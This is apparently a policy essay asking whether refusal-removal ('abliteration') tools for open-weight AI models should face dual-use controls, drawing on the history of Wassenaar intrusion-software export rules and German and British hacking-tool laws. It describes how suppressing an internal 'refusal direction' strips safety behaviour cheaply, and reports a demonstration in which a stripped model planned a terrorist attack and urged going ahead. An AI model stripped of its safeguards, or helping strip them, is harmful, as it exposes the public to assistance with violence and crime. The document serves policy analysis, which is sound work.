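# Should interpretability tools that can strip safety behaviors face dual-use controls?

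## What are refusal-removal tools, and what could a control apply to?

Refusal removal means altering an AI language model so that it stops declining requests its developer trained it to treat as harmful. People do this to open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output) anyone can download, run and alter. One form, abliteration, grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Programmers have since packaged abliteration as software that takes little skill to run. Governments already require export licences for some goods and software with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and the policy question is whether similar controls should cover refusal removal.

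### Open weights and refusal training

Companies such as Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own computers. Users send requests to those computers, so the company can log or filter the exchanges and close accounts. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published open-weight models, and whoever downloads one has a complete working copy. The developer cannot see what that person asks and cannot take the copy back. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability, citing the International AI Safety Report.

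Large numbers of workers train a model to refuse by showing it which requests to decline and how. The training is imperfect, so models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). At least some of the demand for models without refusals comes from people with this complaint.

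Refusal removal differs from jailbreaking in the everyday sense, where a user finds a wording, such as a request posed as a poem, that gets past a model's refusals. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, and a company that runs the model can watch for the wording and block it. Refusal removal changes the model's weights, so every copy of the altered file includes the change.

### The 2024 finding

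*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families and found that refusal in each depended on one internal feature. Suppressing the feature sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

They cautioned that the feature might represent something closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal itself, and that larger or proprietary models might work differently.

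In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, some because they are dangerous, others because they are incomplete or ask for something the model cannot do. They found that different kinds of refusal have distinct internal features built around a shared core. When they suppressed the safety-related feature, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that raised no safety issue. This is evidence against the one-feature account, but it offers little reassurance about misuse, because the safety refusals collapsed. A legal definition copied from the 2024 description of the mechanism would also already be out of date.

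Arditi and colleagues addressed the risk of publishing their method. They pointed out that it was already widely known that anyone with a model's weights could undo its refusals by training it further on harmful examples. Their method was simpler and cost under five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. They conceded that it "marginally lowers the bar" but judged that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models. They also thought that the risk from models at the time was fairly low but could become significant as models improved, and that policymakers would need a scientific consensus on how weak current safeguards are.

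That seems right for 2024, when a competent engineer could already strip a model of its safety behaviors. But the comparison assumed people who could use either method, and automation has since widened that group. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. So the claim may well have been right about the paper, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of later software.

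### Dual-use goods and export control

Something is dual-use when it has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts parts for airliners can also cut parts for missiles. Many ordinary objects fit this definition, and being dual-use doesn't by itself restrict them. Restrictions apply when a government puts an item on a list and attaches conditions to it.

Dual-use controls usually take the form of export controls. An exporter needs a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to a foreign person. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, an engineer who emails technical drawings to an overseas facility has exported them, just as Boeing exports the aircraft parts it ships to a foreign buyer. AI makes it harder to identify the exporter. If a user in China prompts an American model to produce controlled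 technical data, the data has been exported, and the journal considers the most defensible candidate for the exporter to be the company that built and deployed the model and gave the user access.

Refusal removal fits awkwardly under export controls. Someone who posts a program on a public website has no particular buyer to name on a licence application, and someone who runs an altered model at home gets its output without going through a company. Export rules also generally don't cover what two citizens of the same country share within it. Export lists already cover the software that people use to generate, control or deliver intrusion software (software made to evade a device's defences and extract data or change how it runs), so that is the natural precedent to examine. But a government could also regulate tools whether or not they cross a border, by making it an offence to supply them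 or by licensing the firms that sell them.

### Five things a control could reach

A control could apply to at least five things: the published finding, the general analysis library, the removal tool, the model stripped of its refusals, or the hosted service. Each has both beneficial and harmful uses, and an argument that justifies controlling one may not justify controlling another.

The published finding is text and mathematics. Developers and governments can use it as evidence that a safeguard is weak before they decide what to release, which is the use Arditi and colleagues intended. Toolmakers also used it as their starting point. Anyone has been able to read the paper since 2024, so in practice the question is whether to control future findings of this kind.

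A general analysis library is software for inspecting a model, and often for altering its internal workings as it runs. Arditi and colleagues used one, TransformerLens, for their exploratory work. Such libraries are not specific to refusal. A researcher can use one to study how a string of nonsense characters added to a request defeats a model's safeguards, with the aim of fixing them, and someone else can use the same functions to look for the weak point in a newly released model. The rest of the 2024 experiments ran on PyTorch and similar packages, which much of AI development depends on. A rule covering any software used in refusal removal would therefore cover most of the field.

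The removal tool has a much narrower purpose, as it is built mainly to strip refusals. In an alert to clients, the law firm Akerman described an investigation that the Financial Times and Alice published on 25 May 2026. A journalist with no specialist hardware used a free removal tool to strip the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes. According to the alert, the research was already public and the tool automated it. A developer could run the same software on its own model before release to test how well the refusals hold up. Alice also found a cybercrime forum user asking how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending a removal tool. GitHub, which hosts the code for the tool used in the investigation, permits source code that people could misuse, on the ground that it has educational value and benefits the security community on balance.

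Removal tools produce stripped models, which are files of altered weights that a person can run without using the tools themselves. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, told NPR that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. In the same report, NPR also described a case from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, in which a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building. This is a boast in a chat room, and the "uncensored" AI may not have been abliterated, so the case is better evidence of interest than of capability.

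Hunter is more worried that stripped models encourage people. NCITE (2026) described a demonstration in a House committee room on 1 September at which a congressional staffer got a stripped model to plan a terrorist attack. When the staffer asked whether to go through with it, the model answered yes. Researchers set up the demonstration to alarm lawmakers, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, but it does show a harm that doesn't depend on whether the information was already on the internet.

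A hosted service runs a stripped model on its own computers and sells access. Gizmodo reported on one such service from a Palo Alto startup, which launched a new model at the end of August 2026, built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The startup markets it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Its co-founder argues, according to SC Media, that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do to keep up. An attacker who lacks the hardware for a large model could rent the same capability. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

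Unlike the other four, the service is run by a firm with an address and customers, and the firm can still filter what the model produces. It markets its models as not refusing requests, but it told Gizmodo that they will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A regulator could in principle require more refusals.

### Whether any current rule names the tools

News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no law or bill that names refusal-removal tools. The searches covered mostly American and British material, so they could have missed a rule in another country. A broadly worded law might also cover the tools without naming them.

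NCITE showed stripped models to the House Homeland Security Committee in April 2026 and to members and staff from across Congress at the September event, so lack of attention in Washington is not the explanation. Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes NCITE, had not heard of abliterated models before he saw them at that event.

Current American proposals target the companies that develop models. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop a hosted service but would not affect a copy on a laptop. Senate negotiators have a draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block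 unsafe models* (2026). A block might matter for an open-weight model if it came before publication.

The Frontier Act, a House bill (July text posted by Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), comes closer to covering abliteration because it counts unauthorised modification among "critical safety incidents". But people who download open-weight models usually have the developer's permission to modify them, so the phrase seems to fit a break-in at a laboratory better than abliteration of a downloaded model. The bill's definition of risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

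Export controls have already been used on AI models. Roll Call reported that US export controls briefly blocked access to new Anthropic models in June 2026. Those models were closed and ran on a company's own systems, so access could be cut off. Akerman expects policymakers in the United States, the European Union and Britain to reconsider whether open-weight AI should count as a dual-use technology subject to distribution controls. Such a rule could cover the models without mentioning removal tools. Akerman's alert cites no existing rule on the tools.

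The closest thing to a law on these tools is a British offence limited to child sexual abuse images. Section 72 (*Child sexual abuse image-generators*) of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or in "facilitating" their creation, and to possess or supply such a thing. The Act also gives ministers the power to let organisations hold these generators for testing. The offence would clearly cover an image model stripped of its safety behaviors for this purpose. It is less clear whether it would cover a general removal tool. "Facilitating" is a broad word, but a prosecutor would presumably have to show that the maker built or adapted the tool for that use, and the maker could point to the tool's other uses. No court had decided the point by July 2026, when the official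 copy of the statute still marked the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

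## How did export controls on intrusion software fail, and how were they repaired?

Some years before the British statute, governments tried to control hacking tools and had trouble with broad words like "facilitating". In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, added items related to intrusion software. The wording covered much ordinary defensive work. The United States proposed a rule based on that wording in 2015 but dropped it after security researchers objected. It got the Wassenaar wording changed in 2017 and brought its own controls into force in March 2022.

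### The surveillance trade

When several Arab governments fell in 2011, their archives revealed that Western companies had been supplying them with surveillance and censorship technology. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015) collects the press reports. Anderson, a computer scientist, wrote it with Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and New America's Open Technology Institute. In one case it cites, a British firm had offered spying software to the Egyptian government. In another, France opened a judicial inquiry into the company Amesys over the alleged sale of surveillance systems to Gaddafi's Libya.

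A government that buys intrusion software can collect passwords, screenshots and chats from a target's device, record through its microphone and run commands on it remotely. Campaigners had tried to hold the sellers to account in court. The cases were widely reported, but it was less clear that they gave victims any redress, particularly in the United States. Export control looked more promising because an official would review a sale before it happened, and a company that skipped the review would face penalties. It also had precedents in the United States, which had barred exports to Iran of technology for disrupting or monitoring speech since 2010 and in 2012 began restricting devices that impersonate a phone mast to intercept calls.

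Britain and France brought the proposals to Wassenaar. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) also traces the 2013 amendments to the surveillance scandals. It adds that policymakers had come to think of such software as "cyber weapons", and that rules for exporting weapons were the next logical step.

The Arrangement's voluntary character helps to explain what went wrong. Members cannot review or veto one another's exports, and each state puts the lists into its own law as it sees fit. Ruohonen and Kimppa argue that adding a new technology to the list is often politically easy because the Arrangement is voluntary. They also criticise the members for making the 2013 amendments without much public debate. Security researchers, the people most likely to spot a drafting problem, mostly saw the text after the members had agreed it.

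### What the 2013 text covered

As Bratus, Locasto and Shubina pointed out in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (2014), the drafters first defined intrusion software and then listed other things by their relation to it.

The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. First, its maker must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the features of a device that keep hostile code from running. Second, the program must extract or alter data, or change the normal path of another program so that the device will carry out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, tools for reverse-engineering software, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost or stolen equipment.

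Nothing in the text required a licence for intrusion software itself. The new entries covered:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software for developing or producing those systems;
- the technology for developing, producing or using them;
- the technology required for developing intrusion software.

"Technology" in export law means know-how, such as technical data and instructions, so the last entry was a control on knowledge.

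Controlling the platform but not the intrusion software itself makes sense when applied to a company that sells spyware to governments. The customer buys a platform that builds the spyware, plants it on a target's phone and collects what it sends back. The platform is the valuable product, and the spyware ends up on the phones of people who never wanted it. Anderson took the decision to leave intrusion software off the list as a sign that the drafters were trying to avoid overreach.

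The verbs in the controls were too broad. Plenty of defensive software "operates" or "communicates with" hostile code, because that is how people study it. The entry on knowledge had a deeper problem, because a software company needs much the same knowledge to stop an attack as someone needs to write a working one.

### One flaw report under the American proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, proposed its version of the rule on 20 May 2015 in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal was stricter than it had to be. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports to or for the US government. BIS would look favourably on applications to supply American companies and their subsidiaries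 outside certain countries, some business partners in allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

BIS would also, by default, refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

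Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's router. She reports it privately so that the company can fix it before anyone else finds it. A useful report has four parts, and the proposal treated them differently.

Someone reporting a software flaw begins by describing it and its cause. BIS said in its published answers to common questions about the proposal that sharing this information needed no licence. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, criticised the answers in a comment to BIS. He thought this one contradicted the proposal's presumption of refusal, because a detailed account of a previously unknown flaw is exactly the knowledge that lets somebody exploit it.

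She next writes a demonstration, a small program that uses the flaw to make the router do something it shouldn't. On a Windows computer, a demonstration traditionally makes the flawed program open the calculator. If hers also gets past the device's protections, it meets the definition of intrusion software, but she could still send it freely because BIS did not propose to control intrusion software itself.

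The third part explains how to make the attack work reliably despite the router's protections. The company badly needs this explanation because, as Bratus pointed out, software makers give low priority to flaws that their existing protections already block. The most useful findings for them are attacks that get past those protections. But the explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, so she would need a licence to send it.

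The last part is a script she wrote to produce variants of the attack, so that the company's engineers can test their repair against them. The script is software specially designed to generate intrusion software, so it would also need a licence.

She needed permission to report the flaw privately, but not to post everything on a public website, because American export rules don't apply to published material. Publishing would have been less responsible, since criminals would have learned of the flaw at the same time as the company.

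Her chances of getting permission were uncertain. The German company would have needed a contract with a US company to count as a favoured business partner, but she was an individual writing to strangers. The software's maker didn't know about the flaw, so the presumption of refusal might have applied. BIS might well have approved her request, but the flaw would have stayed unfixed while she waited.

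Private sharing of this kind is routine. Bratus wrote that his group's work on "smart grid" electrical equipment would have been impossible without confidentiality agreements, which gave the researchers access to the devices. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so he could have needed a licence to supervise them.

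### The comments

BIS asked for comments and counted almost 300, though the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* puts the number above 300. Many commenters said that the entries were too broad and described their target badly, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple research.

Google was among them, warning of a "significant negative impact on the open security research community" (Vijayan, 2015). The company had a direct interest because it had paid more than $4 million to researchers around the world who reported flaws, according to two of its employees (Martin and Willis, 2015). Such a program depends on researchers in many countries being able to send technical details of attacks to an American company and discuss them with it.

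BIS knew that the rule would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and the notice said so outright. It was not aware of other defensive products that the rule would catch. Bratus supplied several:

- Antivirus companies run captured malware inside a sealed environment called a sandbox and watch what it does. The sandbox exists to communicate with intrusion software.
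- Cisco had released a tool that recovered victims' files from a piece of ransomware by defeating the ransomware's own protections. Bratus argued that the tool met every item in the definition, so software specially designed to deliver such a tool would need a licence.
- Security courses and competitions give students deliberately weak programs to break into. The students' answers are intrusion software.
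- Some research tools find flaws and automatically write a working attack for each, which proves to the software's maker that the flaw is real. These generate intrusion software by design.

Bratus went further and argued that the rule would favour attackers, because defenders can protect whole organisations only by automating their work, and the entries covered automation. Attackers rely on automation too, so the argument depends mostly on the fact that criminals don't apply for export licences.

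The May 2015 blog post *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* objected that the controls gave governments coercive power over public security research, and that this power could frighten researchers into silence even if no government ever used it. If that is right, lenient licensing is only a partial answer.

The human-rights groups wanted a narrower rule rather than none. Their case grew stronger in July 2015, shortly before the deadline for comments, when documents leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of intrusion software. Anderson and the five organisations listed the clients revealed by the leak, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. They admitted that export controls would not end the trade, but thought controls could make a difference because products made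 in Wassenaar countries were often more sophisticated than the alternatives. They also argued that licensing would show governments who was selling what to whom, even when they approved the sale.

They asked BIS to exempt mass-market security software, to issue broad licences for selling penetration-testing products to non-government customers, and to apply the control on know-how only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. These requests all focus on the customer. The software a bank uses to test its own network may be hard to distinguish from the software a secret police force uses to break into phones, but the two customers are easy to tell apart.

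The groups and Bratus disagreed somewhat about the source of the problems. The groups blamed the US government for much of the trouble, since Wassenaar's general notes exempted mass-market software and BIS had withheld that exemption. They warned that a stricter American rule would burden American companies without affecting foreign sellers, who made many of the products at issue. Bratus agreed that BIS had added problems of its own, but he traced the control on tools that "communicate with" intrusion software to the Wassenaar text.

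The Ohio researcher's case suggests that both were right. The United States chose the presumption of refusal and the licence requirement for writing to Germany. But the 2013 text itself covered her explanation and her script, and an exemption for mass-market software would not have applied to a script she had written the week before and shown to one company.

The same BIS proposal covered systems for mass surveillance of internet traffic, which Wassenaar had also added in 2013. That entry applied only to products that performed every function on a list, and it drew far fewer comments. This may be partly because fewer people make such systems, but the groups had themselves contrasted the entry's technical precision with the looseness of the intrusion entries.

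The US government decided it couldn't fix the problem by amending its own proposal, so in 2016 and 2017 it went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text. Changes to the control lists need the consensus of all members, including Russia.

### The 2017 changes

Wassenaar published the new text in December 2017. *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that put the text into American law, describes three significant changes.

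The members removed the loosest terms, "operation" and "communication with," and added "command and control," which means directing intrusion software once it is on a target's machine. The entries now covered systems and software specially designed for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. A sandbox communicates with malware but doesn't command it in a break-in, so most sandboxes should now fall outside the entries. Because "generation" was kept, tools that write attacks automatically, including the researcher's script, remained on the list.

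The members also excluded know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Federal Register (2021) defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response is the exchange of necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. The researcher now needs no licence to send her explanation to the German company. If she sends the same pages to a colleague abroad who is simply interested in how such attacks work, the exclusion doesn't obviously cover her.

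The exclusion is also limited to the entries on technology, so it exempts her explanation but not her script, which is software.

The last change excluded software that only provides updates and upgrades. Such software delivers code to other people's machines and changes how they run, so a company could reasonably have worried that the old text covered it. The exclusion applies if the update runs only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator and does not produce intrusion software or a platform for it.

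Grooten (2017), writing from the security industry, expressed relief in the title *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. He also thought it made sense for an arms-control arrangement to cover digital weapons, since they play an important role in global conflicts. He described the Arrangement as still quite controversial among security professionals, for partly libertarian and partly practical reasons.

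### The licence exception for cybersecurity exports

BIS took almost four more years to turn the new text into an American rule, which it published on 21 October 2021. By then the Commerce Department was describing the rule's purpose in the campaigners' terms. According to the law-firm alert *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), the department wanted to help ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices". The alert listed China and Russia among the rule's targets.

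With this rule, BIS reversed the 2015 default by creating a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that lets exporters send the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exception's limits depend on the country, the customer and the use.

American export law sorts countries into lettered groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 hold the countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba. Group D has five numbered lists, each for a particular concern, such as national security (D:1) or arms embargoes (D:5). Some friendly countries are on these lists. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan were each on at least one when BIS wrote the rule. The table gives the main limits as of August 2026, according to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

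| Who receives the item | Can the exporter use ACE? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E:1 or E:2 | No | None |
| A government customer in any Group D country | No | Limited transfers to police, courts and national incident-response teams in a few friendly countries |
| A non-government customer in D:1 or D:5 | No | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response; deemed exports; intrusion items for banks, insurers, health providers and US subsidiaries |
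| Anyone else | Yes | None |
| Anyone at all, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of an unauthorised use | No | None |

An exporter who can't use ACE may still apply for a licence or rely on another exception.

For the Ohio researcher, ACE solves the problem that the 2017 text left. Germany isn't in Group D, so she can send the script without a licence. If the router's maker were a private company in a D:1 country, she could still send it, because she would be doing so for vulnerability disclosure. She also no longer has to worry much about her foreign students, unless they come from a Group E country or act for a Group D government.

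She may still need a licence to help a company that a state partly owns. The definition of a government customer includes telephone and internet providers in which a government holds 25 per cent or more of the voting shares, or can appoint most of the board. Suppose she finds a flaw in the network of such a provider in a Group D country. She doesn't need a licence to send a written explanation of how to attack the network, because the 2017 exclusion for know-how applies to every kind of recipient. But she does need one to send the script that would help the provider's engineers test their repair, because ACE's limit on government customers applies even when the purpose is to report a flaw.

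That result is odd, but the campaigners were worried about spyware sales to Group D governments, and any seller could call such a sale defensive.

The limit on use bears most directly on surveillance. It rules out ACE when the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the item to affect an information system, or the information in it, without authorisation by the system's owner, operator or administrator. A dissident doesn't authorise the police to read her phone, so on a plain reading an American company that sells phone spyware needs a licence even when the buyer is a friendly government that appears on none of the lists. An official then decides whether to allow the sale, which is more or less what the human-rights groups had asked for.

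Law firms were less enthusiastic. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) judged ACE so "highly fact-specific" that it would be useful for only a narrow set of transactions. Steptoe saw good and bad news for the security community, which would still have compliance duties and costs. Both firms advise exporters, so they have some interest in the rules looking difficult. Still, the rules are complicated to apply. To send one script, the researcher has to classify it, check the recipient's country against up to seven lists, find out who owns the recipient, and decide what she has reason to know about the recipient's plans.

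### The final rule of 2022

BIS postponed the start of the controls from 19 January 2022 to 7 March. It received 12 comments this time, and on 26 May it answered them and issued the final rule in the Federal Register (2022).

Several of the changes clarified the rule. Commenters had called the definition of a government customer vague, so BIS added a list of examples and the 25 per cent test. It also corrected its own mistake, which had let exporters send any listed item to police and courts in countries such as Israel. BIS had meant to allow only "digital artifacts", the traces an intruder leaves on a system.

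Products that use encryption come under a separate licence exception, which had no bar on unauthorised use. Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022) explains that an exporter could therefore have added encryption to a hacking tool and sent it under that exception instead. BIS closed this loophole by adding the same bar to the encryption exception.

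One commenter warned BIS that the limits on people acting for governments would discourage cross-border work with researchers and "bug bounty hunters", who find flaws for rewards, because a company would have to check a person's government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that companies would sometimes have to check but kept the requirement, reasoning that Group D governments could otherwise get the tools through individuals. It expected little effect on legitimate work because the requirement was narrow.

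Other commenters wanted wider definitions of disclosure and incident response, because researchers often share information about attacks when no particular flaw is awaiting repair, sometimes to prevent an incident. BIS replied that much of what the commenters described, such as sharing the tactics of malicious actors, needed no licence. It left the definitions unchanged and promised to explain the scope in published guidance. A February 2022 edition of that guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) already had at least 34 questions. In one, a penetration tester who travels to clients with the software on a laptop asks whether that needs a licence.

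Comments fell from almost 300 in 2015 to 12 in 2021. This is decent evidence that the repairs met the main objections, because the same companies and researchers had shown in 2015 that they would write in when a rule alarmed them. The drop doesn't prove that the remaining burden is small, since the 2021 comment period was somewhat shorter and six years of argument may have worn people out.

### Evidence on the effects

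Most claims about the burden on research were predictions about a rule that never took effect. Threatpost's *UK Student's Research a Wassenaar Casualty* (2015) reports a concrete case. Grant Wilcox, an ethical hacking student at the University of Northumbria, said the Wassenaar rules were one reason he decided not to publish the exploits he had developed for his dissertation.

Wilcox's case is a single example, it predates the repairs, and he had other reasons for holding back. It is still informative because he may have held back more than he had to. BIS was saying at the time that its proposal would cover neither exploits themselves nor published material, but British officials might have read the text differently, and a student could hardly be sure. This is the kind of chilling effect predicted in the May 2015 blog post, where a rule can deter people without being enforced.

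BIS forecast that the final controls would lead to 170 additional licence applications a year. It expected 120 of these to come from products already on the control list, based on 2020 shipments, and 50 from the new intrusion entries. It had no export data for the new entries, so it estimated the 50 from overall American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. It expected about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries to qualify for ACE.

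BIS estimated that the paperwork for the 170 applications would cost $2,520 a year, or about half an hour each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS answered that no commenter had offered data or another figure. The commenter was surely right about the total cost of compliance. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms, so BIS counted nothing for exports under ACE, which require none. Most of the work comes earlier, when exporters determine whether they need a form, and the estimate leaves out researchers who give up at that stage.

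It is harder to say whether the controls reduced abuse. In its 2021 and 2022 notices, BIS estimated the paperwork the controls would require, but not how many sales to repressive governments they would stop. It could hardly have measured the effect by the time of the final rule, which came less than three months after the controls took effect.

The American controls may have only a modest effect, because they bind exporters under American jurisdiction, and the best-documented seller in the 2015 debate was Italian. Other Wassenaar members apply the lists at their own discretion. Ruohonen and Kimppa noted in 2019 that Brazil, China and Israel remained outside the Arrangement, so a government that couldn't buy from a member could try sellers there. But if Anderson and the five organisations were right that the most sophisticated products came from member states, buyers who went elsewhere would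 have got something worse.

The same groups had asked BIS in 2015 for a transparent process to assess the rule once it was in force and adjust it if it covered too much or too little. Such a review would naturally start with licensing records, which would show how many companies apply to sell these products to governments, which governments, and how often BIS refuses. Anyone could then compare the total with the forecast of 170. The records would miss sales that companies never attempted because of the rule, and research that people like Wilcox decided not to share.

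## What happened when states and vendors tried to restrict hacking tools?

A criminal law on hacking tools, unlike an export control, can apply to a programmer who never deals with anyone abroad. Britain passed such a law in 2006 and Germany in 2007. Both laws worried security researchers, who need many of the same programs as criminals. Germany's constitutional court resolved most of the uncertainty in Germany in 2009 by interpreting the law narrowly. In Britain, researchers' legal risk still depends largely on how prosecutors interpret the law.

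Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing product, only to buyers it has vetted, but criminals have long used pirated copies. Fortra and its partners began a campaign against those copies in 2023, and two years later Fortra said it was seeing 80 per cent fewer of them.

### The Budapest Convention

The German law grew out of the Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that states began signing in Budapest in November 2001. Article 6 requires them to punish people who make, sell, obtain, import or distribute a device, including a program, "designed or adapted primarily" for any of four crimes: breaking into a system, intercepting data, damaging data or seriously disrupting a system.

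According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty, criminals often need tools to break into computers, so a black market in these tools may develop. The drafters wanted the law to apply before anyone used the tools, and they cited a 1929 convention on counterfeit money as a precedent. They counted both posting a program online and compiling links that help people find it as making it available.

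After a long debate about dual-use tools, the drafters compromised by limiting the offence to devices whose makers designed or adapted them mainly for crime. A court decides this by looking at the device itself. The drafters rejected a narrower offence, limited to devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, because they thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that. They also rejected a broader one that would have covered every device, including those that companies make and sell legally, and made guilt depend entirely on the person's intent. They expected the test they chose to "usually exclude dual-use devices" on its own.

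The treaty also requires the person to have a direct intent that somebody use the device for one of the listed crimes. Article 6 explicitly excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The report gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies design to test their own products.

Even with these limits, not all the states agreed that they needed the offence. The treaty lets a state opt out of most of Article 6, as long as it still punishes people who sell or distribute passwords and other access codes.

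Article 6 would be a poor fit for refusal removal, because someone who alters a model on their own computer isn't breaking into anybody else's. A removal tool's main purpose is to strip refusals, which isn't one of the listed crimes.

### Germany's test of purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code took effect on 11 August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such a crime. Other sections apply the same rule to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The maximum penalty at the time was a year in prison.

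The German text left out the word "primarily" and the exception for authorised testing. Stuckenberg's *Stellungnahme*, submitted to parliament as written evidence, pointed out that people can commit these crimes with harmless everyday programs, so a program's suitability for crime alone must not be enough to bring it under the law. The upper house of parliament thought the draft very broad and asked whether it protected people who test systems in good faith.

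The official answers didn't quite agree. The government first said the law covered a program if crime was one of its purposes, even if it had others. It then told the upper house that dual-use tools fell outside the law altogether. The lower house's legal affairs committee added that courts should read the section in line with the treaty, so that it covered only programs made primarily for crime. Parliament passed the text unchanged, so none of these explanations appeared in the statute.

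Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, and BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) describes their situations in some detail:

- A manager at a security company ran penetration tests for clients. His staff used ordinary analysis tools, but also programs from anonymous hacker forums, whose authors had probably written them for crime.
- A computing professor in Berlin taught students to use security tools and put the programs on his home page, where anyone could download them. He warned students not to attack other people's computers. He assumed that a few did it anyway, and had heard reports of it.
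- A Linux user feared that he could be committing a crime just by installing nmap, a program that examines computers over a network. Administrators use it to check their own systems, and hackers often use it to study a target.

On 18 May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because the law didn't affect the people who filed them. But it gave them most of what they wanted by interpreting section 202c to cover a program only if somebody developed or modified it intending to commit one of the crimes, and only if that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program itself or in marketing and distribution clearly aimed at illegal use.

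A program's suitability for crime isn't enough, even if it is especially suitable. The court based this partly on the ordinary meaning of "purpose", which it looked up in several dictionaries. It also compared the section with Germany's law on counterfeiting equipment, which explicitly refers to suitability. Even under that law, legal commentators exclude a good colour photocopier because it has other uses. Punishing people for a program's suitability would go beyond the wording of the statute, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

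The professor and the Linux user had shown only that criminals could use their programs, so section 202c didn't cover those programs. The manager's case was harder because the programs from hacker forums probably did meet the section's definition. But his clients had agreed to the tests, so he wasn't preparing a crime. He could legally obtain such programs and pass them to colleagues, even if other visitors to the forum were likely to be criminals.

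This reading protects people who share real malware less well than it protects dual-use tools. The treaty requires direct intent, but the court worked from the prevailing view among German scholars that a weaker form is enough, in which a person expects and accepts that somebody will use the program for crime. The professor had complained about this standard because he did expect some misuse. The court never had to decide whether he had accepted that misuse, since the law didn't cover his tools. A lecturer who posted actual malware on an open page would seem to be in a weaker position than a manager who kept it inside his company.

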